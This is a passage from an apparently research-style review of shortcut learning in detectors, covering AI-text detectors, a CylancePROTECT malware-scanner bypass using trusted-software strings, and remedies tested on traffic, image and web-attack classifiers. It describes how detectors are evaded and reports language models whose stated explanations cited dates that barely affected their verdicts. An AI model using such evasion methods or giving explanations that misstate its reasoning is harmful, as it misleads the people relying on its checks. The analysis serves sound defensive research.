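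### Whether predictability is a shortcut

Measurements by Al Ali and colleagues on Czech text suggest that a detector relying on H could also flag human writing as AI-written. In their main collection of newspapers, magazines and books, H averaged 3.30 for human texts and 2.14 for AI-written ones, with little overlap. The last column estimates how much human writing in each genre a detector would flag if its threshold were the midpoint, 2.72, assuming H is normally distributed.

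| Texts by people | Average H | Standard deviation | Estimated share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newspapers, magazines and books | 3.30 | 0.27 | 2% |
| Essays by non-native speakers | 3.48 | 0.57 | 9% |
| Essays by native schoolchildren | 3.19 | 0.49 | 17% |
| Online news | 2.82 | 0.36 | 39% |
| Thesis abstracts from 2020–21 | 2.34 | 0.36 | 85% |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.40 | 0.30 | 86% |

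The detector would do well on the texts used to set its threshold but would flag most human-written abstracts and encyclopedia articles. In Czech, it would also flag native children more often than non-native speakers. Al Ali and colleagues explain that grammatical errors make a text less predictable, and that in Czech, with its many word endings, this outweighs the effect of a small vocabulary.

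Predictability is still a legitimate signal, because it follows from how language models choose words. It remains useful within a genre. AI-written Wikipedia articles, for example, averaged 1.67, compared with 2.40 for human-written ones. Predictability becomes a shortcut when a detector applies one threshold to every kind of writing, because the score then partly measures genre and fluency.

A detector that uses predictability more carefully can still miss much AI-written text. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two language models, flagged almost none of the manuscripts in Park and colleagues' test. But when Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested it in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, it missed more than two thirds of the AI-rewritten abstracts from each model they tried.

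Dropping predictability doesn't fix the problem with genre either. Al Ali and colleagues trained a simple detector on word frequencies alone. It was 99% accurate on held-out texts from the main collection, but it flagged 80% of the thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT.

### Current text detectors

The best commercial detectors now very rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago evaluation, tested three of them and one open-source tool on 1,992 passages in six genres, from news to résumés. The commercial detector Pangram had false-positive and false-negative rates of essentially zero on medium and long passages. It was the only one of the four to detect AI text reliably while keeping false positives to 0.5% or less. The open-source tool was unsuitable for any serious use.

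Larger tests in 2026 also found few false positives. Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 scientific abstracts from 2009 to 2018 in Nakajima and Mizuno's test and 2 of 20,100 older web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found no false positives among 9,687 human-written documents, though one of these researchers works for Pangram's maker.

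Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a rival product, GPTZero, on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from before ChatGPT, and they found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had to take an English test. The 2023 result therefore does not seem to hold for GPTZero, though it may still hold for some free tools, which teachers can easily find online.

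These tests rely on old texts because nobody can be sure whether a person or an AI wrote the new ones. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that Pangram flagged none of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Among the recent abstracts, it flagged 26.6% of those in theology and 2.1% of those in chemistry. Theologians may use AI more, or the detector may be reacting to their style. The older abstracts favour the first explanation, since Pangram flagged none of the 74 from theology, but that sample is small and writing habits can change.

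Karr and colleagues also report that higher scores correlated with long words and academic vocabulary. But they calculated this from originals and AI rewrites pooled together, so the correlation may only mean that the AI used such words more often. It doesn't show that a person who writes this way is at risk of a high score.

### Misses that depend on the model version

A detector with a low false-positive rate can still miss many machine-written texts. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language model versions rewrite the same abstracts and submitted 400 rewrites from each to Pangram. It labelled 6.5% of the GPT-5 rewrites "fully human-written", but 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The age of the model did not predict the result. The developers withdrew this version of Pangram soon after the test, so the figures may not apply to its successors.

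To look for a cause, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors. One trained on rewrites by Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, while one trained on Muse-Glimmer itself caught 97.4%. Across all pairs of versions, detectors transferred worse the more the two versions' vocabularies differed (rank correlation −0.85). Characteristic words are real evidence of who wrote a text, but they identify particular versions of a model rather than machine writing in general. Pangram may fail for the same reason. Its pattern of errors is consistent with this, but Nakajima and Mizuno could not inspect its features.

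### Disputes that a score cannot settle

Institutions already act on these labels. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened submissions to one of its tracks with Pangram and rejected 178 of about 970 (18.4%) without review. If Pangram's false-positive rate on old abstracts carried over to these submissions, the expected number of wrongly flagged papers would be below one. It is less certain what a flag means. When Karr and colleagues asked a language model to improve the prose of existing abstracts, Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of the results. Those flags were correct in the sense that the wording was partly the AI's, but some institutions allow such help.

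Literary prizes and publishers had similar disputes. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that writers who say they were falsely accused don't know what triggered the result. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes the same problem with detectors that return only a label and a score, and notes anecdotal reports that autistic writers are at risk of being misclassified.

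Several of the accused authors were Black, which led to charges that the detectors were racist. The computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty disputes this in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?* (2026). Chakrabarty found that Pangram classified two older stories by one accused author as fully human. Comparing an author's later work with their earlier work is a sensible check because the author's background and much of the style stay the same. But two stories are too few to establish an error rate for any group, and they can't prove how the author wrote the later story.

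Changing the input is a better way to learn what a closed detector uses. Desai and colleagues did this with general-purpose language models, which now detect AI text about as well as Pangram and also explain their verdicts. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text placed it before AI writing existed. That would be a poor rule, since an AI can rewrite an old document and keep its dates. The researchers replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026. At most four verdicts changed for Opus 5.5 and two other leading models, no more than when the same prompt was run twice, so the dates had little effect on these decisions despite appearing in the explanations. A fourth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, changed 30 of its 190 verdicts on whether the ideas came from a person, 29 of them towards "AI".

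### Trusted strings in a malware scanner

In July 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber reported a weakness in CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used machine learning to judge whether a program was malicious. Strings typical of trusted software could outweigh a file's malicious content, so the scanner passed programs it had previously blocked.

Such strings are reasonable evidence in a training collection, where they occur mostly in harmless programs. But they don't make a program harmless, and an attacker can include them too. The strings mark the harmless class, so relying on them leads a detector to miss attacks.

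The evidence of shortcut reliance is more direct here than in the sepsis case, because the malicious part of each file stayed the same while the verdict changed. It does not show how the scanner weighted its other features or how often real attackers had exploited the weakness.

BlackBerry, which had bought Cylance earlier that year, confirmed the problem but denied that it was a universal bypass. It said the technique defeated one of the product's several protective components, and only in some circumstances. Within days, the company announced a fix that added checks for manipulated files, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

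## Trials of remedies

BlackBerry's fix for its malware scanner included removing the features that attackers could most easily change. Builders can also address a shortcut by changing the training data, the training method or the labels. Each remedy is based on the claim that the detector will then judge the content.

A held-out test can't show whether a remedy works, and may make one that does look worse. In the running example, dropping the status code and retraining lowers accuracy on the old log by 1.1 points, but on the live site it more than doubles recall and removes most of the false alarms. Trials are informative when they use data in which the shortcut no longer matches the label.

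### Removing or randomising fields

Most recent traffic classifiers strip some fields before training. Wang and colleagues list what the designers took out:

| Model | Fields removed or randomised |
| --- | --- |
| YaTC, NetMamba | Ethernet header, IP addresses |
| ET-BERT | Ethernet header, whole IP header |
| netFound, TrafficFormer | Further fields, such as sequence and acknowledgment numbers, TCP timestamps and the server name |

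Wickramasinghe and colleagues object that the designers relied on general assumptions about which fields are shortcuts, without checking the dataset at hand. They found that the designers' shorter lists of fields to remove leave many shortcuts in place. With their designers' preprocessing, ET-BERT and YaTC were 91% and 93% accurate at telling ten websites apart. When the team randomised all the fields it suspected of being shortcuts, accuracy fell to 59% and 68%.

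Removing the server name reduced accuracy surprisingly little. YaTC's accuracy fell from 44% to 38% and ET-BERT's from 17% to 16% on inputs taken from the start of a connection, with addresses and ports already randomized. This is probably because both models read a fixed number of bytes. Firefox puts the name early in its opening message but Chromium puts it later, so the name was often outside the bytes they read.

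Builders have to remove a field from the training data as well as from live traffic. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested three models with IP addresses left in the packets, set to zero in the test data only, and set to zero in both the training and test data. The table gives macro-F1.

| Model and task | Addresses intact | Zeroed in testing only | Zeroed in training and testing |
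| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ET-BERT, websites | 82.4% | 4.3% | 35.3% |
| YaTC, malware and ordinary apps | 99.4% | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| NetMamba, malware and ordinary apps | 99.4% | 86.4% | 99.4% |

For YaTC and NetMamba, the entire drop in score came from the mismatch between training and test data. ET-BERT stayed 47 points below its original score even after retraining, either because the addresses held information the model could not get elsewhere or because a model pretrained on other data handled the zeros poorly.

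YaTC's score on this task fell from 99.1% to 75.2% when Yu and colleagues kept all flows started by the same machine on one side of the split. Its full recovery therefore doesn't mean that it had begun to rely on sound evidence.

When one field is removed, a model can rely on others instead. On a collection of VPN traffic, removing the destination port and retraining a linear model lowered its score by 0.1 points. A model given only the destination port lost 48 points when packets from the same flow could no longer appear in both the training and test sets, so it must have scored at least 48% before that. Since the port predicted so much alone but removing it made so little difference, other fields probably carry similar information, as with the status code and the error-page flag in the two-tree forest. This is an inference, since Yu and colleagues conclude only that removing a field and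 testing it alone measure different things.

Another of their experiments varied the share of source addresses that appeared in both the training and test data. With every field present, going from no overlap to complete overlap raised accuracy by 32 to 33 points. After the team masked hardware addresses, packet numbers, IP addresses and ports and retrained the models, complete overlap still added about 8 points. Masking removed roughly three quarters of the advantage, but the models could presumably still recognise familiar sources from the remaining data.

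Removing shortcut fields also changes which detectors look best. *Traffic-CBM* (Jin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) removed addresses and ports for every method it compared. It also removed the server name in CipherSpectrum, a collection of traffic from about 40 websites. CSTNET is the larger website collection used in several of the studies above.

| Method | Main input | Accuracy, CipherSpectrum | Accuracy, CSTNET |
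| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FS-Net | Sequence of packets | 98.0% | 81.8% |
| AppScanner | Flow statistics | 95.4% | 51.0% |
| YaTC | Bytes | 42.4% | 89.2% |
| NetMamba | Bytes | 40.8% | 89.5% |

The byte models may have done well on CSTNET because its handshakes contain readable server settings, which Liu, Mao and colleagues' model also seemed to depend on. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) removed the server name from both collections and concluded that the useful information in strongly encrypted website traffic is mainly in the sequence of packets. LEXNet, a lightweight classifier in its comparison, was still 76% to 87% accurate.

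Jin and colleagues give no scores from before the removal, so their results don't measure any loss in performance it caused. Removal can discard legitimate evidence, as it may have done when Roy and Minu's models stopped detecting DNS beaconing.

### Matching the two classes

Some shortcuts cannot be removed by deleting a field. Image compression, for example, affects every pixel. Builders can compress both classes the same way so that compression no longer predicts the label.

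Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, tried this on GenImage, a large dataset for training detectors of AI-generated images. Its real photographs are JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space, and most were saved at quality 96 out of 100. Its generated images are PNG files, which keep all the detail. The photographs also vary in size, while each generator's images are all one size, between 128 × 128 and 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

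The team first checked whether detectors used these differences. Detectors missed many more generated images once the images were compressed, but compression might have destroyed the traces that generators leave. The team therefore compressed real photographs, which have no such traces. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney recognised 80.4% of uncompressed photographs of faces as real, compared with 94.8% of those compressed at a quality of 95 and 100% at a quality of 60. The detector had learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph.

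Size mattered too. A detector trained on 128-pixel images made most of its errors on real photographs with one side of about that length.

Grommelt and colleagues then matched the classes in two steps. They kept only photographs with a quality of 96 and compressed the generated images to the same level. Next, they kept only photographs of 450 to 550 pixels on each side, paired them with 512-pixel generated images, and used equal numbers of both for each subject. The training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. They tested two kinds of network on images from all eight generators:

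| Training data | Accuracy, ResNet50 | Accuracy, Swin-T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 71.7% | 74.1% |
| Matched for compression and size | 82.7% | 85.8% |

Both networks improved by more than 11 points with less than a quarter of the data. Matching compression alone barely improved accuracy on unfamiliar generators, but it raised average accuracy on images compressed to a quality of 95 from 53.9%, close to chance, to 67.2%.

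Accuracy fell by about 7 points when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images were tested on images from Wukong, another 512-pixel generator. The original detectors had apparently done well on Wukong partly because its images were the same size.

The second step also changed how the team cropped images and balanced their subjects, so matching sizes may not explain the whole gain. But the table probably understates that gain, because the original detectors were tested on uncompressed generated images, where their shortcut still worked, while the team compressed those images before testing the new detectors.

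Matching works only for the properties that researchers thought to match. Grommelt and colleagues warn that their detectors could still learn a difference in style between the photographs in GenImage and those used to train the generators. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) generates variants of real images, so that the two classes also show the same content. It also includes a test collection in which neither class has been JPEG-compressed.

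*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed photographs. This precaution requires no retraining and can expose a detector's reliance on compression, but it does not remove that reliance.

### Collecting the data again

A team that controls the machines it records can remove the cause of a shortcut. *In Search of netUnicorn* describes three rounds of such fixes for a detector of password guessing against a web service. The netUnicorn team recorded training traffic on a university campus, using more than 40 small computers in places such as the library and dormitories, and tested the detectors on traffic between machines at three cloud providers. In each round, the team trained four kinds of model on 84 flow features and used Trustee to extract surrogate trees.

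In the first round, the trees separated the classes almost entirely by the packets' time-to-live value (TTL). Nearly all the machines that sent harmless traffic were the same number of hops from the server, so their packets arrived with the same TTL. On the cloud network, the detectors classified packets with other TTLs as attacks and raised many false alarms.

For the second round, the team used more varied machines. The top rule now tested the server's initial TCP window, which the team also judged to be a shortcut.

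For the third round, the team changed the attack tool to open a new connection for every guess, which slowed the attack, and added a larger and more varied set of harmless traffic. The top rule then tested the average size of the client's packets. The team considers this sensible because repeated login attempts resemble one another.

| Round | Top rule in the surrogate tree | F1 on campus | F1 on the cloud network |
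| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | TTL at most 63 | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 |
| 2 | Server's initial window at most 504 bytes | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 |
| 3 | Client's average packet size at most 89 bytes | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

The campus scores fell as the cloud scores rose, so anyone who chose by campus scores would have kept the first set of detectors.

The third round changed both the attack tool and the harmless traffic, so the jump in F1 can't be credited to the window size alone. If the cloud recordings also used the altered tool, the third detectors also had the advantage of training on the kind of attack they would face.

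The team also tried simpler remedies. This table gives F1 on the cloud network for each kind of model:

| Training data | Neural network | Boosted trees | Random forest | TabNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second round, unchanged | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Second round, window size removed | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Second round, noise added to window size | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
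| First-round design, more data | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Third round | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

For the neural network and TabNet, another type of neural network, removing the window size worked almost as well as making new recordings. It made the two tree-based models slightly worse, perhaps because they learned another shortcut from the remaining 83 features. Recording more traffic with the original design gave better results than using the second round's more varied machines. Finding a shortcut and fixing its apparent cause was not enough until the third round.

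Even the final detectors depended partly on the attack tool. When the team switched to another password-guessing program, average F1 fell to 0.84, mostly because the detectors missed attacks. Training on both tools in equal parts raised it to 0.93, but a third tool might cause another drop.

### Changing the training

If new recordings are impossible, builders can change how the algorithm uses the old ones. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all records, so a rare kind of record has little influence. Group-robust optimisation first sorts the records into groups by label and by the value of the suspected shortcut, then minimises the loss of the group that does worst:

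min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y)

θ stands for the model's parameters, n_g is the number of records in group g, and the sum runs over those records. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with a high loss after every step, and trains on the weighted total of the group losses.

The running example has four groups:

| Group | Requests | Share the error rule gets wrong | Share the text rule gets wrong |
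| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks with an error code | 900 | 0% | 30% |
| Attacks without one | 100 | 100% | 30% |
| Harmless requests with an error code | 180 | 100% | 1% |
| Harmless requests without one | 8,820 | 0% | 1% |
| All requests | 10,000 | 2.8% | 3.9% |

The error rule is the most accurate on average but is always wrong in two groups. The company can flag or ignore each of the four combinations of signals, which gives 16 possible rules. Of these, the text rule has the lowest error in its worst group, at 30%, so group-robust optimisation would choose it.

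Balancing only the two classes would make the problem worse. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, the error rule would be 94% accurate and the text rule 84.5%, a much larger gap than in the original log. The netUnicorn team balanced the classes by generating artificial records. F1 on the cloud network was between 0.41 and 0.75 in the first two rounds, so equal classes did not remove the shortcuts.

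Last-layer retraining uses the same groups but changes less of the model. The earlier layers of a neural network turn its input into features, and the last layer weighs those features to reach a decision. Builders train the network as usual, freeze the earlier layers, and refit the last one on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group.

Suppose the two internal features are simply the error code and the suspicious text. Trained on the whole log, a logistic last layer gives them these weights:

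w_status = ln[(0.90 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.02)] = 6.09

w_text = ln[(0.70 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.01)] = 5.44

The smallest of the four groups has 100 requests, so the balanced set has 400. Half the attacks and half the harmless requests in this set have an error code, so the status weight drops to zero. The text weight stays at 5.44 because the two signals are independent within each class. The company would then have to adjust the model's probabilities, since attacks make up half of the balanced set but only a tenth of the log.

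Both methods require records labelled with the value of the shortcut, though last-layer retraining needs these labels only for its balanced set. A status code already has its own column in the log, but someone would have to label the background of a photograph. Both methods also need records in every group. If all the attacks in the log had drawn an error, the group of attacks without errors would be empty, and neither method could separate the two signals.

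Group-robust optimisation can also fail with large networks because, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, they may memorise the training examples that lack the shortcut instead of learning the relevant features. A network that memorised the 100 attacks without an error code would have a low training loss in every group, so there would be no high group loss left for the method to reduce.

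Retraining the last layer can raise the weight of a text feature that the earlier layers already compute, but it can't create a new one. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, a nearly perfect shortcut suppressed the learning of the true rule, so retraining the last layer of such a network would probably recover little of that rule.

Neither method can tell whether the error code is a shortcut, and both would discard it even where it is good evidence.

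### Marking where the attack is

Builders can mark the content that matters instead of naming the shortcut. *Achieving Interpretable DL-based Web Attack Detection through Malicious Payload Localization*, presented by Li, Mei and colleagues at a security conference in 2026, describes such a system, WebSpotter. They were concerned about shortcuts. For example, a detector may treat a page address as malicious because it appears only in the training attacks.

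WebSpotter works with a neural network that has already learned to detect attacks in the text of web requests. It splits a flagged request into units, such as one header, one part of the address or one form field, and scores each unit's influence on the decision. The detector represents every token i as a list of numbers, e_i. WebSpotter scales these numbers up from zero to their actual values in m = 50 steps and averages the gradient of the detector's output f along the way:

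G_i = (1/m) · Σ ∂f((k/m)·e) / ∂e_i, for k from 1 to m

The importance of a token is the product G_i · e_i, and the importance of a unit is the sum of its tokens' importances. A random forest then classifies the unit as malicious or not, using its importance, the highest scores among the other units, and a numerical summary of its text.

The team trained this forest on attack requests in which people had marked the malicious units. It used only 1% of the training attacks, which came to 117 requests for CSIC, a dataset of requests to an online shop. The table shows how well several versions located the malicious units. FPAD is a dataset the team built, with a separate set of new attacks for testing.

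| Information used to locate the attack | F1, CSIC | F1, FPAD | F1, FPAD's new attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text of each unit, with marked requests | 0.499 | 0.828 | 0.834 |
| Importance above a threshold, no marked requests | 0.959 | 0.947 | 0.921 |
| Importance and text, with marked requests | 0.972 | 0.988 | 0.970 |

The method in the second row treats a unit as malicious if its importance exceeds the request's average by more than one standard deviation, and this usually picked out the right units. The detectors therefore seem to have based their decisions in these datasets mostly on the attack text. The choice of importance method matters, though. When the team substituted SHAP in the full system, F1 on CSIC fell from 0.972 to 0.537.

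One exception was a request with SQL code in the login field, where the threshold method also marked a harmless email address, probably because its characters were rare in the detector's training data. WebSpotter corrected this by using the text.

WebSpotter doesn't change the detector, so a detector that relies on a page address will keep relying on it. If WebSpotter finds no malicious unit in a flagged request, the detector might have used a shortcut. But WebSpotter's random forest learned only from attack requests, and Li and colleagues did not test it on harmless requests that the detector had wrongly flagged.

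The team used the detector's output to write firewall rules that match text patterns in particular parts of a request. These rules inspect only the content, whatever the detector relied on. On traffic from one government web application, the rules raised a firewall's recall from 36% to 98%. That figure may overstate the benefit, because the team wrote the rules from attacks that the firewall had missed and describes no separate set of attacks for testing them.

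Training the detector itself to locate attacks was harder. The team added a second output to a detection network so that it learned to classify requests and locate attacks together. Even with every attack marked in the training data, its F1 for location was only 0.13 on CSIC and 0.43 on FPAD. The comparison does not test whether this training made the detector rely less on shortcuts.

### What one must know in advance

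The remedies differ most in how much the builders must already know about the shortcut:

| Remedy | Knowledge required | Other requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove a field | Which field is the shortcut, and which others could replace it | A retrained detector |
| Match the classes | Which property differs between them | A way to equalise it, or enough records that already match |
| Collect again | How the recordings created the link | Control of the machines and attack tools |
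| Group-robust optimisation | Which property is the shortcut, and its value in each training record | Examples of every combination with the label |
| Last-layer retraining | The same, but only for a small balanced set | Earlier layers that already represent the content |
| Mark the attack | Where the malicious content is | Readable content, and experts to mark it |

The netUnicorn team discovered the shortcuts one at a time, and each time someone had to recognise that a rule in the surrogate tree made no sense. Mutalib and colleagues accepted the window-size rule on another dataset. An expert who did the same here would have stopped at the second round.

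Marking the attack is the only remedy here that doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular shortcut. Two experts took more than 16 hours to mark all the attacks from the government application, but marking 1% of them may be enough. Floods and port scans, however, contain no malicious passage to mark.
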